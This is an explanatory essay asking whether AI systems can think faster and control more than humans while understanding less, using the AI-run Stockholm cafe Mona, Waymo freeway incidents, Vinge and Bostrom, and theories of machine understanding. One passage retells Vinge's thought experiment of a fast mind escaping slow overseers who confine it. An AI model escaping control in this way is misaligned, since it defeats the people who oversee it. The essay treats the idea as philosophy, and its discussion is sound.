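# Can AI Think Faster and Control More Than Humans Without Human-Level Understanding?

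## What does the question ask?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now write, calculate and plan faster than people in many kinds of work, and companies have begun to let them spend money, drive vehicles and direct staff. Whether these systems understand what they are dealing with is a separate question. Philosophers have argued about it for decades, and engineers face it whenever a capable system makes a mistake that no person would make.

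A café in Stockholm is a small example. Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that gives AI systems real businesses to run and watches the results, opened it in April 2026 with an AI manager called Mona. Human baristas make the coffee, and Mona does nearly everything else. It arranged the electricity and internet contracts, secured permits for food handling and outdoor seating, advertised for staff and opened accounts with wholesalers, according to The Star's *The barista is human but an AI agent runs this experimental Swedish cafe* (2026). In its first week of managing stock, it also ordered 120 eggs, although the café has no stove. When the baristas objected, Mona suggested using the high-speed oven, and they replied that the eggs would probably explode. *5th May 2026* (Willison, 2026) quotes this from Andon Labs' account, which also says that Mona ordered 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes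 for fresh sandwiches and sent the police a sketch of the outdoor seating without having seen the street. According to tportal's *Kafićem u Stockholmu upravlja AI*, Mona at first offered job applicants interviews in person, although it has no body.

A child could have caught most of these. The question is whether a system could go much further in the same direction, thinking faster and controlling more than people do while still understanding less.

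Mona only hints at such a system. It started with 300,000 kronor, about $28,000, and had lost 93.8% of that by June, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026). In November the café still made no profit and sold fewer than ten items or orders on most days, according to *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026). But the losses are weak evidence about understanding, because much of the early money went on one-time setup costs and nobody ran the same café under a human manager for comparison. The eggs are better evidence, for reasons that depend on what kind of machine Mona is.

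### Models, tokens, agents and harnesses

Mona is built on a large language model, which is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable settings. Engineers tune these settings by making the model predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. They usually then train it further to answer questions and do tasks. The pieces of text are called tokens, and a 750-word page of English is about 1,000 tokens. The model produces one token, adds it to the text so far, and uses the longer text to produce the next. In any given reply, it can draw only on its settings, which training has fixed, and the text so far, which has a maximum length called the context window.

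A model alone only produces text. An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal, using tools such as email or a payment account. The word comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that trains systems by reward. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* explains that in reinforcement learning an agent receives an observation and returns an action, the environment returns a new observation, and the loop repeats. The harness is the software that runs a model through this loop. It gives the model information, keeps its notes and carries out its actions. If the model writes an order for eggs in the agreed format, the harness places the order and adds the supplier's reply to the text that the model reads next. Any test of an agent therefore tests the model and the harness together. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*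 notes that agents are also hard to test because they work over many turns, changing things in the world and adjusting to intermediate results.

Mona's ordering mistakes may come from missing records rather than poor understanding. Besides the eggs, Mona ordered 6,000 napkins for a tiny café. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs told reporters that the limited context window probably caused the ordering problems, because Mona has no record of an old order once it drops out of the window. A human manager who couldn't remember or look up past orders would over-order too, however well he understood catering. Better note-keeping in the harness might fix this.

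The mistake with the eggs is harder to explain by memory. Mona had the information that the café owned a high-speed oven, which usually combines microwaves with hot air. Warnings about eggs bursting in microwave ovens are common in print, so the model's training data very probably included them. Mona seems to have failed to connect these facts, which is the kind of failure at issue here. Understanding a subject means grasping how its parts depend on one another, although philosophers disagree about what that grasp consists of.

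Andon Labs later switched Mona from Google's Gemini to OpenAI's GPT-5.5. One barista found the new version much more exact about stock, down to the number of boxes. But it scheduled a delivery for 5 a.m. on a Sunday, when the driver had no key, no door code and no way to leave the goods, and it took a booking for a 150-person event without telling the staff. Mona still made mistakes, though different ones, and it is hard to tell from outside how much of the fault lies in the harness.

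### Speed, control and understanding

Speed is how quickly a system completes a given piece of thinking, measured in words per second or by the time to finish a whole job. Control of resources is the power to decide what happens to money, machines, computers or people's work. An owner may grant a system that power, as Andon Labs did, or the system may take it. Human-level understanding is always of a stated subject, and is at least as deep, and as reliable in new cases, as a competent person's.

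Speed, control and understanding don't always occur together. A pocket calculator multiplies two eight-digit numbers faster than a person can, but it controls nothing, and few people would say it understands arithmetic. An heir may have the legal power to sell a shipping company without being able to read its accounts or do anything quickly. An adviser who takes a week over every question and owns very little may understand that company better than anyone else.

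Speed, control and understanding can therefore each be high while the other two are low. But the question is whether speed and control can be high together while understanding stays low, and some combinations may be unstable. The heir, for example, keeps his fortune because managers who understand shipping run the business and courts defend his title. Without those people, the fortune might not last a year, so his control may depend on other people's understanding.

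Speed is also different from the number of copies that run at once. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a filing with the US road-safety regulator, covers 3,871 Waymo driverless taxis, all with the same generation of driving system. On 18 May 2026, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes where construction was under way. Waymo said the system had wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, had failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. Running more copies doesn't make any one car think faster. It lets the same system drive more cars at once, but those cars share a weakness, whereas seven human drivers would have had different habits.

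"More than humans" is also imprecise. A system might control more than a typical person, more than the richest or most powerful person, or more than everyone else combined. A fleet of 3,871 cars is already more than one person could drive, but it is a trivial share of what humanity controls. Evidence that a system controls more than a typical person therefore doesn't show that it controls more than everyone else combined.

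### Vinge's dog and Bostrom's three forms

The best-known attempt to separate a faster mind from a deeper one comes from the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) was answering the engineer Eric Drexler, who thought that people could confine superhuman machines and use their results safely. Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked at home, with only limited data access to the outside, by masters who think a million times more slowly. A year of the prisoner's thinking would take about 32 seconds of the masters' time. The prisoner would have years to look for a way out while only a few minutes passed for the masters, and Vinge had little doubt that the prisoner would find one.

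Vinge used the term "weak superhumanity" for a mind equivalent to a human one but faster. "Strong superhumanity" would be more than a higher clock speed. He admitted that it was hard to say precisely what it would be like, and instead asked whether a dog's mind, sped up enormously, would arrive at a single humanlike insight after a thousand years of its own time.

At a million-fold speed-up, those thousand years would take less than nine hours. Vinge clearly expected the answer to be no, but he gave no argument beyond the thought experiment itself. The prisoner in his own escape story is a person, who knows what locks are for and can guess what the masters want to hear. If the fast dog were in the same house, the outcome would be much less certain. It might scratch at the door for a subjective century, or it might work the handle after enough random pawing. So the case for escape depends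 on human understanding as well as speed, except where trying everything is enough.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom took up the same distinction in *FAQ* (Bostrom, 1998), writing that no amount of speeding up would turn a dog's brain into the equivalent of a human one, though he added that the line between weak and strong superintelligence might not be clear-cut. A year earlier, in *Genius dogs* (Bostrom, 1997), he had described a half-joking case on the other side. An experimenter trains twenty poodles to perform the basic steps of a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to fixed rules and can in principle carry out any computation. Each dog receives its input as coloured lights and answers by pushing with a paw. The experimenter then copies the dogs' brains into a gigantic computer, writes the instructions on the tape, and at every step takes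 the answer most of the dogs give, because bored dogs make mistakes but rarely all at once. With the right program on the tape, the dogs together perform feats of genius.

Both stories can be right because the speed is applied to different processes. Vinge's dog still has a dog's thoughts, while Bostrom's poodles carry out a program they know nothing about, and any insight in the output has to come from that program. Bostrom explicitly assumed that whatever a brain does is computable, so such a program could exist. A faster clock speeds up whatever process is already running, so we can't tell from an AI system's speed alone which story it resembles.

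Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* replaced the two-way split with three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence can do "all that a human intellect can do, but much faster" (quoted in Chen, 2023, *From HLAI to Superintelligence*). A whole brain emulation, which is a working software copy of a particular brain, would qualify if it ran on fast enough hardware. At ten thousand times biological speed, it could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any existing mind across many general fields. It does best on problems that split into parts its members can solve and check separately. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter in the quality of its thinking, much as people are smarter than other animals.

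Bostrom defines speed superintelligence as a system that can do everything a human intellect can do, but faster. If abilities are the test of understanding, such a system has human-level understanding by definition, so it cannot show that an AI could think faster than humans without that understanding. Quality superintelligence fits the question even less. Collective superintelligence comes closest, since each of its members may understand very little, but its definition also requires outstanding performance across many general fields.

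The older definition in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) requires a superintelligence to be an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including general wisdom and social skills. A fast, powerful but shallow system would not qualify. The definition leaves open whether the system is conscious. It also excludes companies, which can do things that no individual can but are not intellects and do worse than a single brain in many fields. Companies can still control a lot without being fast. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the 2014 book, observes that companies, governments and academic fields often move more slowly than the people who work in them.

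### Three senses of "can"

"Can" in this question could mean three things: that the idea of such an AI involves no contradiction, that people could create one, or that the situation could last. The answers may differ. For example, a spinning top can stand on its point in the first two senses, but it eventually falls over.

The first sense is conceivability, or whether the description of a fast, powerful system that understands less than humans do contradicts itself, as "married bachelor" does. The answer depends on what understanding is. If it consists in what a system can do, then any shortfall in understanding would show up as worse performance on some task, so a system that beat people at every task could not understand less than they do. If understanding requires the right internal representations, a system might perform every task flawlessly and still lack it.

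In the second sense, the question is whether any system today fits the description. Only evidence can settle that, and each subject needs its own, because an agent that handles permit applications competently may fail at tasks involving eggs. A fair comparison with people also has to allow for failures caused by a missing camera or a full context window, which don't by themselves show a lack of understanding.

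In the third sense, the question is whether the gap could last as systems improve. It could close if understanding caught up. According to the reading guide, Bostrom claims that the three forms of superintelligence have the same "indirect reach", because each could eventually bring about the others. For example, a fast mind with human-level understanding could use its extra centuries to design one that understands more. But that argument starts from a mind already at the human level, and it is not obvious that a mind with less understanding could do the same. Engineers can also try to close the gap themselves, with mixed results so far. By 29 June 2026, Waymo had updated every affected car to recognise freeway construction zones better. In November, three of its cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from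 freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo said that the recent encounters on that road involved no collisions or injuries.

The gap can also close when a system loses what it controls. California's motor vehicle department responded to the November incidents by barring Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Mona spent most of its starting money in under three months, but the café stayed open. Andon Labs wants to learn how AI agents behave with real money, so a manager that loses money is still useful to it. An owner with such reasons can keep a system in charge long after the system's own decisions would otherwise have ruined it.

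## What would count as human-level understanding?

Mona's order of 120 eggs looked like a failure of understanding, but checking that impression requires a more precise claim. *Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) puts every such claim in the form "S understands T", where S is a system and T is the target, or what the system understands. The claim also needs an account of what understanding consists of. The paper, by four researchers from psychology, philosophy and computer science, sets out the main accounts without defending a single one, so that people who disagree can tell whether they disagree about the machine or about what "understanding" means.

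"Mona" could mean the language model alone, the model with its harness and tools, or the whole café, including the baristas. The model and harness ordered the eggs, but the café as a whole understood eggs well enough to keep them out of the high-speed oven, because the baristas did. What is being understood matters just as much, since Mona was better with permits than with eggs.

### Two programs and a falling object

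Most accounts of understanding are either model-based, requiring the right internal representations, or ability-based, looking only at what a system can do. Chen and colleagues compare the two with an example from school physics.

Two programs predict how far an object falls in a given number of seconds. LOOK-UP uses a lookup table, which pairs each time with a distance observed in a real fall. EQUATION calculates d = 0.5 × g × t², where d is the distance, t is the time and g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared. For two seconds, it gives 19.6 metres. On one test, LOOK-UP answers 83% of the inputs correctly and EQUATION only 76%. EQUATION does worse because its formula ignores air resistance, which slowed the falls recorded in LOOK-UP's table.

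On a model-based account, EQUATION understands falling objects better despite its lower score. Its formula represents how distance depends on time and shows that doubling the time quadruples the distance. LOOK-UP contains only pairs of numbers, with nothing connecting the entry for two seconds to the entry for four.

On an ability-based account, which system understands more depends on which ability we mean. If it is scoring well on this test, LOOK-UP understands more. If it is predicting falls in general, EQUATION understands more on this account too, because it can handle times that are not in the table. For 2.5 seconds, for example, EQUATION gives 30.6 metres, while LOOK-UP has no answer. Researchers usually mean the general ability, so they add unfamiliar cases to their benchmarks, the standard tests they use to compare AI systems.

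So, given a new input, the two accounts agree. They would disagree only if LOOK-UP's table covered every possible input, because then no test could distinguish the programs. Ned Block's imagined lookup machine and John Searle's Chinese Room are thought experiments about such cases.

Each account has a weakness that the other helps address. A person's brain might encode Newton's law of gravitation while the person kept misapplying it, and few of us would say they understood gravity. A representation therefore has to affect what the system does. On ability-based accounts, it is hard to infer a general ability from past successes. If EQUATION predicts well in a vacuum, we could credit it with understanding falling objects, or only medium-sized objects falling in a vacuum. More tests would narrow this down, but any claim about an ability goes beyond the cases tested. Looking inside the program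 gives a reason to expect its success to continue.

Some philosophers would add further requirements to either account. One is the right causal history, meaning the model or ability must come from suitable contact with the target. LOOK-UP might meet this requirement, since its entries record real falls, but that would support the claim that it understands those falls, not that it understands gravity. Another requirement is conscious experience, which seems more relevant to understanding grief than to understanding gravity and doesn't help to choose between the two programs.

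### Why people look for understanding

People usually ask whether someone understands a subject to decide something practical, such as whether to trust a doctor's advice or learn from a particular teacher. In *Why We Care About Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) argue that the concept of understanding exists to serve this need. We want other people to have robust competence, which means they keep succeeding when conditions change, including when conditions are unfamiliar. We can't observe this directly because we see only a few past performances, mostly under routine conditions. So we use understanding as a proxy, since it is easier to check.

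For example, a new driver may know to pull over when the temperature gauge is in the red. A mechanic knows that coolant carries heat from the engine to the radiator, and that a faulty thermostat can block its flow. Both would stop the car, so they might behave the same way on the road. We could quickly tell them apart by asking what would happen if the thermostat stuck, and we would learn from their answers whom to trust with a fault that neither had seen before.

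However, robust competence can rest on things other than understanding. Queloz and Beckmann contrast Achilles, whose success in battle rests mostly on strength, speed and reflexes, with the astronomer Johannes Kepler, whose predictions rested almost entirely on his grasp of how planets move. A machine could be like Achilles and succeed in many conditions because it was fast and could try a vast number of options, without the understanding we normally look for behind such competence. Robust competence is a good proxy for understanding when we choose a mechanic because a mechanic doesn't have time to try a vast number of repairs.

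Queloz and Beckmann propose that a system understands a subject if it has an internal model that preserves the subject's structure and helps to predict and compress data about it. Compressing data means describing it in fewer symbols. For example, a million letters that alternate between A and B can be written as "repeat AB 500,000 times", because anyone who can predict the next letter doesn't need to store it.

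Some computer scientists go further and say that understanding is compression. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin put it as "comprehension is compression". But there are different ways to compress the same data. Kepler condensed two decades of Tycho Brahe's planetary observations into three laws, and a stenographer could also have shortened Brahe's records by rewriting them in shorthand. Only Kepler's laws help predict where Venus will be next month, because they use regularities in the planets' motion, while the shorthand uses regularities in Brahe's notation. Compression shows that a system has picked up some structure, but not whether that structure belongs to what the data describes or to how the data was written down.

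The saving can be written as an inequality. Let L stand for the length of a description in bits, D for the data and M for the model. The model compresses the data if

L(M) + L(D|M) < L(D).

L(M) is the number of bits needed to describe the model, and L(D|M) is the number needed to describe whatever the model failed to predict. An outcome to which the model gave probability p takes −log₂ p bits to describe, which is one bit for an even chance and about ten bits for a one-in-a-thousand chance. If LOOK-UP stores every observation, its model is as long as the data, so it saves no bits. EQUATION needs one short formula and a small correction for each fall, so it saves more bits as the number of observations grows.

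On this view, one system understands something more deeply than another when its model is more compact, predicts new data more accurately and applies to more phenomena. Brahe recorded where the planets were, Kepler found the patterns in their motion, and Newton found laws that explained those patterns and also applied to comets and falling objects.

A model can be deep even if people can't read it. Human understanding has to fit into a small memory, and people also have to display it to earn trust and pass it on to students. These constraints favour short, general principles. A machine that engineers train only for accurate prediction is under much less pressure to be brief, and may end up predicting accurately from a model too complicated to explain. Queloz and Beckmann call this opaque understanding, and by their definition it is still understanding.

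A machine's inability to explain its reasoning is therefore weaker evidence against understanding than the same inability in a person. A good explanation from a language model is also weaker evidence for understanding, since the model's training text contains many explanations by people who did understand. Errors may be more informative, because a system without understanding tends to fail erratically, whereas EQUATION's errors follow a pattern that comes from one false assumption. It ignores air resistance, so it overestimates distances, and does so far more for a feather than for a stone.

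### Concepts, facts and principles

Engineers can inspect and alter a language model's internals much more easily than a brain's. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) use the results of such work to distinguish three tiers of understanding.

The lowest tier is conceptual understanding, which connects different descriptions of the same thing. Researchers at Anthropic found a pattern of activity in the model Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. When they set this pattern to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, it answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. This showed that the pattern affected the model's answers and didn't just correlate with the topic.

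State-of-the-world understanding connects concepts to represent facts, such as the fact that Marie Curie was a physicist. It can also include tracking facts that change. For example, a small model trained on moves in the board game Othello tracks the positions of the discs.

Principled understanding, the highest tier, means grasping a rule that unifies many facts. The clearest example comes from clock arithmetic, in which 9 + 5 = 2 because the count starts again after 12. Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small network on similar sums in which the count starts again after 113, so 55 + 71 = 13. They gave it examples but never the rule. At first the network got the training examples right but did badly on sums it had not seen, as a lookup table would. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100%.

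When the researchers examined the network, they found that it had come to treat each number as a turn around a circle. One step is 360/113 degrees, or about 3.19. To add 55 and 71, the network in effect turns by 175.2 degrees and then by 226.2, which makes 401.4. That is one full circle and 41.4 degrees, which is 13 steps. The network carries this out with formulas from school trigonometry, such as

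cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.

On a single circle, neighbouring answers such as 12 and 14 score almost as well as 13. The network therefore repeats the calculation at five frequencies and adds up the scores. Only the right answer scores well at all five, so it gets the highest total. Nanda's team also penalised large internal settings during training, so one general method incurred a smaller penalty than a long list of memorised sums.

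The network had started out like LOOK-UP and ended up like EQUATION. Its internal workings and its success on new sums changed together, so it would count as understanding this kind of addition on both accounts. But it was a tiny network with a single task. Beckmann and Queloz say that large language models contain a "motley mix" of sound methods, shortcuts and memorised text, all running in parallel. For example, Claude 3.5 adds 36 and 59 by combining an estimate of about 92 with separate calculations of the final digits to get 95.

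A language model can contain the right method for a problem and still give the wrong answer because a shortcut overrides that method. Researchers have found a mechanism in language models that correctly follows the form of a logical argument. Yet the same models are less likely to accept a valid argument when its premises are absurd, for example that all apples are "vegetations" and all vegetations are institutions.

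### The two camps of 2023

*The debate over understanding in AI's large language models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2023) described a field split into two camps. One camp held that language models truly understood language, though not yet as well as people do, while the other held that the models had learned the form of language without its meaning because they had no experience or mental model of the world. In a 2022 survey of 480 language-processing researchers, 51% agreed that a model trained only on text could in principle understand language in some nontrivial sense, and 49% disagreed.

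One of the sceptics' good examples was a model called BERT, which came close to human performance on a test of picking the statement that fitted an argument. Researchers then noticed that words such as "not" helped give away the right answer. When they removed these clues, BERT did no better than guessing. BERT is very old by the standards of 2026, so this result is weak evidence about current models, but the general lesson still holds. Millière and Buckner (2026) point out in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that a model can be right for the wrong reasons, and can also fail for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. Mona's full context window is an example of the second problem.

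*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as "deeply divided" over whether models understand what they read and write, but several recent positions fit neither side. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, argues that these systems often understand, but that their understanding falls short of the scientific ideal because it unifies the facts only weakly. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, object to treating understanding as all or nothing. They argue that mental abilities vary in degree even among people, so a model that fails a puzzle may still have some of the ability that the puzzle tests. If they are right, the useful question is how much a system understands, and "human-level" is a point on that scale.

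### Which human, and at what?

People put that point in very different places. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports a scale by Morris and colleagues that starts with systems equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person. Its expert level requires a system to match the 90th percentile of skilled adults, and its top level requires it to outperform everyone. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes comparing AI with a representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI with the full range of human mental abilities.) *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses the abilities that well-educated individuals often have, not their combined knowledge. Comparing AI with everyone alive would lower the bar because, as *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) notes, the world's population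 includes babies and people with age-related cognitive decline.

For a question about control, the best comparison is with a competent person in the same role. Most adults couldn't run an electricity grid, so a system that understood grids better than the average adult might still be a terrible choice to run one. Requiring it to match the world's best grid engineer would be too strict, since less skilled engineers run most grids adequately. For Mona, the comparison is with the café manager Andon Labs could have hired instead.

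Whether AI understanding is human-level depends partly on the subject, because machines and people have different strengths. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) observes that people are hopeless at large-scale arithmetic that is trivial for a computer. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) describes the abilities of modern AI as "jagged" because language models hold far more facts than any individual, while some of their other abilities remain surprisingly limited. An average over many subjects would hide this unevenness, which matters because controlling something usually requires several kinds of understanding at once. A café manager has to deal with food, staff, suppliers and permits, and being very good at permits doesn't make up for a dangerous mistake with food.

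Average scores can mislead even within one subject. A high mark in the bar exam is good evidence that a law graduate can handle legal problems, because in people the knowledge behind the mark usually comes with related abilities. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, scored in the top 10%, but as Chen and colleagues point out, the exam may not have tested the same general ability in the model. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) describes the same problem for a doctor who asks an AI model about a puzzling patient. The doctor is asking because the case is unusual, and a score of 95% on a benchmark of medical cases would not show whether the model relies on how the disease works or on superficial clues that happened to work in the test.

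It also matters which cases make up the other 5%. One system might fail only on the rarest diseases, while another occasionally fails on cases that any medical student would get right. Speed increases the number of mistakes even when the error rate stays the same. At a 5% error rate, a person who makes 20 decisions a day gets one wrong, while a system that makes 20,000 gets 1,000 wrong. Still, judging a machine by its worst error would be unfair, since competent people do foolish things when they are tired. A fair test would give people and machines the same unfamiliar cases, information and tools, and compare how often and how badly they fail.

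Finally, "human-level" could mean either human-like or at least as deep as a human's. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) separates functional understanding, roughly the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks, from the embodied and experiential understanding that people have. If only the human-like kind counts, a machine could run the world economy well and still lack human-level understanding because it had no body. The answer to the main question would then be an easy yes, but it would tell us little about what such a machine might get wrong. Mitchell and Krakauer raised the possibility that AI systems have new, nonhuman forms of understanding, citing AlphaZero, which plays chess, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Depth and reliability are better standards because they allow for that possibility while excluding a system that succeeds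 only in familiar conditions.

Even with depth and reliability as the standard, what it would take for a fast and powerful system to lack human-level understanding depends on the account:

| What understanding requires | When a fast, powerful system would lack it | Could it still match people at every task? |
|---|---|---|
| The right abilities | It gains speed and control through some abilities, but handles unfamiliar cases worse than a competent person | No |
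| The right internal model | It succeeds through stored answers, shortcuts or search, and its model of the subject is shallower than a competent person's | Yes, in principle |
| The right causal history, as an added condition | Its model or abilities did not come from suitable contact with the subject | Yes |
| Conscious experience, as an added condition | It has no experience of the relevant kind | Yes, if the tasks can be done without experience |

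## In what sense do AI systems think faster than people?

Whether an AI system is faster than a person depends on what we time. "Speed" can mean the clock rate of the chip, the time a model takes over each step of thought, the number of copies running at once, or the time from the start of a task to its end. Mona, an AI system, can write an application for outdoor seating faster than a café manager can, but then it has to wait for the police to answer. A café owner who wants tables outside by June cares only about the total time, including that wait.

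### Ticks and tokens

A modern AI chip's internal clock ticks about two billion times a second, millions of times faster than a neuron, which rarely fires more than a few hundred times a second. This ratio doesn't measure how much faster the AI thinks, because each token it produces takes many ticks. A model that writes 100 tokens a second uses about 20 million ticks for each one. In that time the chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory and do billions of multiplications with them, and the fetching often takes longer than the multiplying. The brain also does a lot between one firing of a neuron and the next, because it has tens of billions of neurons working at the same time.

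The token is a more useful unit for a language model, which writes one token at a time. Output speeds vary a lot. In September 2025, the testing firm Artificial Analysis measured a median of 313 tokens a second for gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download, according to a press release from Clarifai (2025), which hosted the model. The largest models tend to be slower. According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*, about 10,000 OpenAI agents wrote roughly 130 billion tokens in 88 hours in September 2026 while proving that the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down. That is about 41 tokens a second for each agent, including any time it spent waiting. According to Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026,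 writes up to 30% faster than its predecessor, and customers can pay double for output up to 2.5 times faster.

### Thirty times the pace of speech

Assuming a round figure of 100 tokens a second and three quarters of a word per token, a model writes 75 words a second, or 4,500 a minute. People speak at about 150 words a minute, so the model produces words about 30 times as fast.

That doesn't make it 30 times faster at thinking. Speech is a poor measure of how fast people think, since a driver can brake for a child without first composing a sentence. Many of a model's words are also working notes. Suppose it writes 12,000 tokens of reasoning and then a 150-word answer. The reasoning takes two minutes and the answer two seconds, while a person who knows the subject could have given the same answer in one minute. Fable 5, an earlier model in the same line, always reasons before it answers.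 Dan Shipper, whose company tested it early, found it ideal for large jobs that he could leave running but a poor fit for quick exchanges, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5*.

A model can also finish sooner by writing less. On OpenAI's own test of long professional projects, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra with 22% fewer output tokens, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Failed attempts reduce the speed advantage. If a model gets a job right one time in four, it needs four attempts on average, which cuts a 30-fold advantage to 7.5-fold, before counting the time spent checking each attempt.

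Waiting also limits how quickly an AI system can finish a task. An agent may need 20 to 100 turns to complete a task, according to Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape*, and on many of those turns it has to wait for a program to run or a web page to load. Suppose a job takes a person ten hours, six spent thinking and writing and four waiting for tests to finish. A system that thinks 30 times faster does the thinking and writing in 12 minutes but still waits four hours, so it finishes the job only about 2.4 times faster, and even infinitely fast thinking would raise that to only 2.5.

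Something like this may be happening in AI research. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Ramez Naam reports that token use per researcher at OpenAI rose 124-fold while experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold, which he takes as a sign of diminishing returns. Some of the extra tokens probably went to work other than experiments, so the figures don't show how much of the shortfall was due to waiting. But faster writing doesn't provide the chips or time that an experiment needs in addition to an idea.

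Direct comparisons of people and agents on the same task are harder to find than output speeds. Fable 5 spent nine and a half hours building a research tool for Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, but nobody timed a programmer on the same job. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Anthropic, which sells the model, advising users to pick a task they would expect to take a week, hand it over and check back in the morning. If a week means 40 working hours and the night lasts 14, this rule of thumb implies that the model is about three times faster.

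People and agents at least attempted the same problem in the Navier-Stokes case. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for a solution, and OpenAI's whole effort, including a formal check of the proof, ran from 1 to 6 September 2026. But mathematicians did not work only on this problem for those 26 years, and the agents could start from what people had already published. The comparison shows that the agents were much faster, but the ratio of 26 years to six days doesn't measure how much faster they think.

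### What extra copies can speed up

Running many copies of an AI system speeds up work that can be done in parallel, but it can't shorten a chain of steps in which each depends on the one before. A hundred copies of Mona could interview a hundred job applicants at once, but no single interview would end sooner, because Mona has to hear each answer before choosing a follow-up question. It also can't sensibly hire anyone until the interviews are over.

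Computer scientists express this limit in a formula known as Amdahl's law. If s is the share of the work that must happen in order and n is the number of copies, then

speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/n).

If 5% of a job must be done in sequence, 1,000 copies of an AI system finish it 19.6 times as fast as one copy, and a million copies would still be less than 20 times as fast.

Some jobs are easy to divide among many AI agents. A team of 1,000 Fable 5.2 agents took 30 hours to rewrite the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. An earlier research version of Claude had taken 11 days. Long proofs can be divided this way because they consist of many smaller results, which different agents can write and check separately. The model had also changed, so the improvement can't all be attributed to teamwork.

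The Navier-Stokes agents worked a total of about 880,000 hours, equal to a century of continuous work by one agent. They did this in 88 hours because so much of the work could happen in parallel, but any chain of ideas that built on one another still had to fit into those 88 hours. The agents also had to keep each other informed, and sent 2.7 million messages, about one per agent every 20 minutes.

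AI agents can coordinate poorly as their group grows. Researchers at NTT Research and Harvard tested agents on a game in which each sees part of a national flag and the group has to agree on the country. Groups of about 16 did best, according to Mreža's *Može li biti previše AI agenata?*. Smaller groups lacked evidence, while larger ones split into camps whose members kept confirming one another's guesses. The figure of 16 probably doesn't generalize beyond this game, and training may change the limit. OpenAI now trains some models alongside other agents and gives them tools for sending messages, according to Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”*.

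The number of copies of an AI model that the world's chips can run is growing quickly. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, by Li, published by the research group Epoch AI in November 2026, estimates that the combined capacity for running agents, across all AI chips sold so far, grew 4.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026. The chips' raw computing power grew 2.6-fold over the same period, by Epoch's count. Epoch measures capacity by estimating how many requests a chip can serve at once when each comes with 262,000 tokens of stored context and adds about 1,000 new ones. By this measure, Nvidia's GB300 chip has eight times the capacity of the older H200. Its lead in peak arithmetic is far smaller, but capacity also depends heavily on memory and the connections between chips.

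*Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) gives Epoch's 90% range for the year's growth in total AI chip capacity as 4.2- to 5.1-fold. It reports that in one check with a real model, the GB300 handled only about half the work the index predicted. That makes the absolute capacity less certain than the growth rate, which would stay the same if every chip fell short by the same proportion. Epoch expects growth to slow because Nvidia's next generation should improve performance per chip only about 2.2-fold.

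Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, used a forecast of chip production from 2025 through 2027 to estimate that the hardware could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents using the most capable current models. Together, these agents would work as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. The United States has about 100 million knowledge workers. An agent that never stops works 168 hours a week, so it counts as roughly four full-time employees even if it thinks no faster than they do. Li and Bye add that agents can work much faster than people but that the quality varies, and an hour of work can be worth very little if someone has to redo it.

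### A definition that leaves out the clock

In the best-known mathematical definition of machine intelligence, none of these kinds of speed counts. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, the computer scientists behind *Universal Intelligence* (2007), define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment here can be any task or game, provided that a computer program can describe how it behaves. The agent takes turns with the environment, as in reinforcement learning, and collects rewards. Its intelligence, written Υ (the Greek letter upsilon), is

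Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ.

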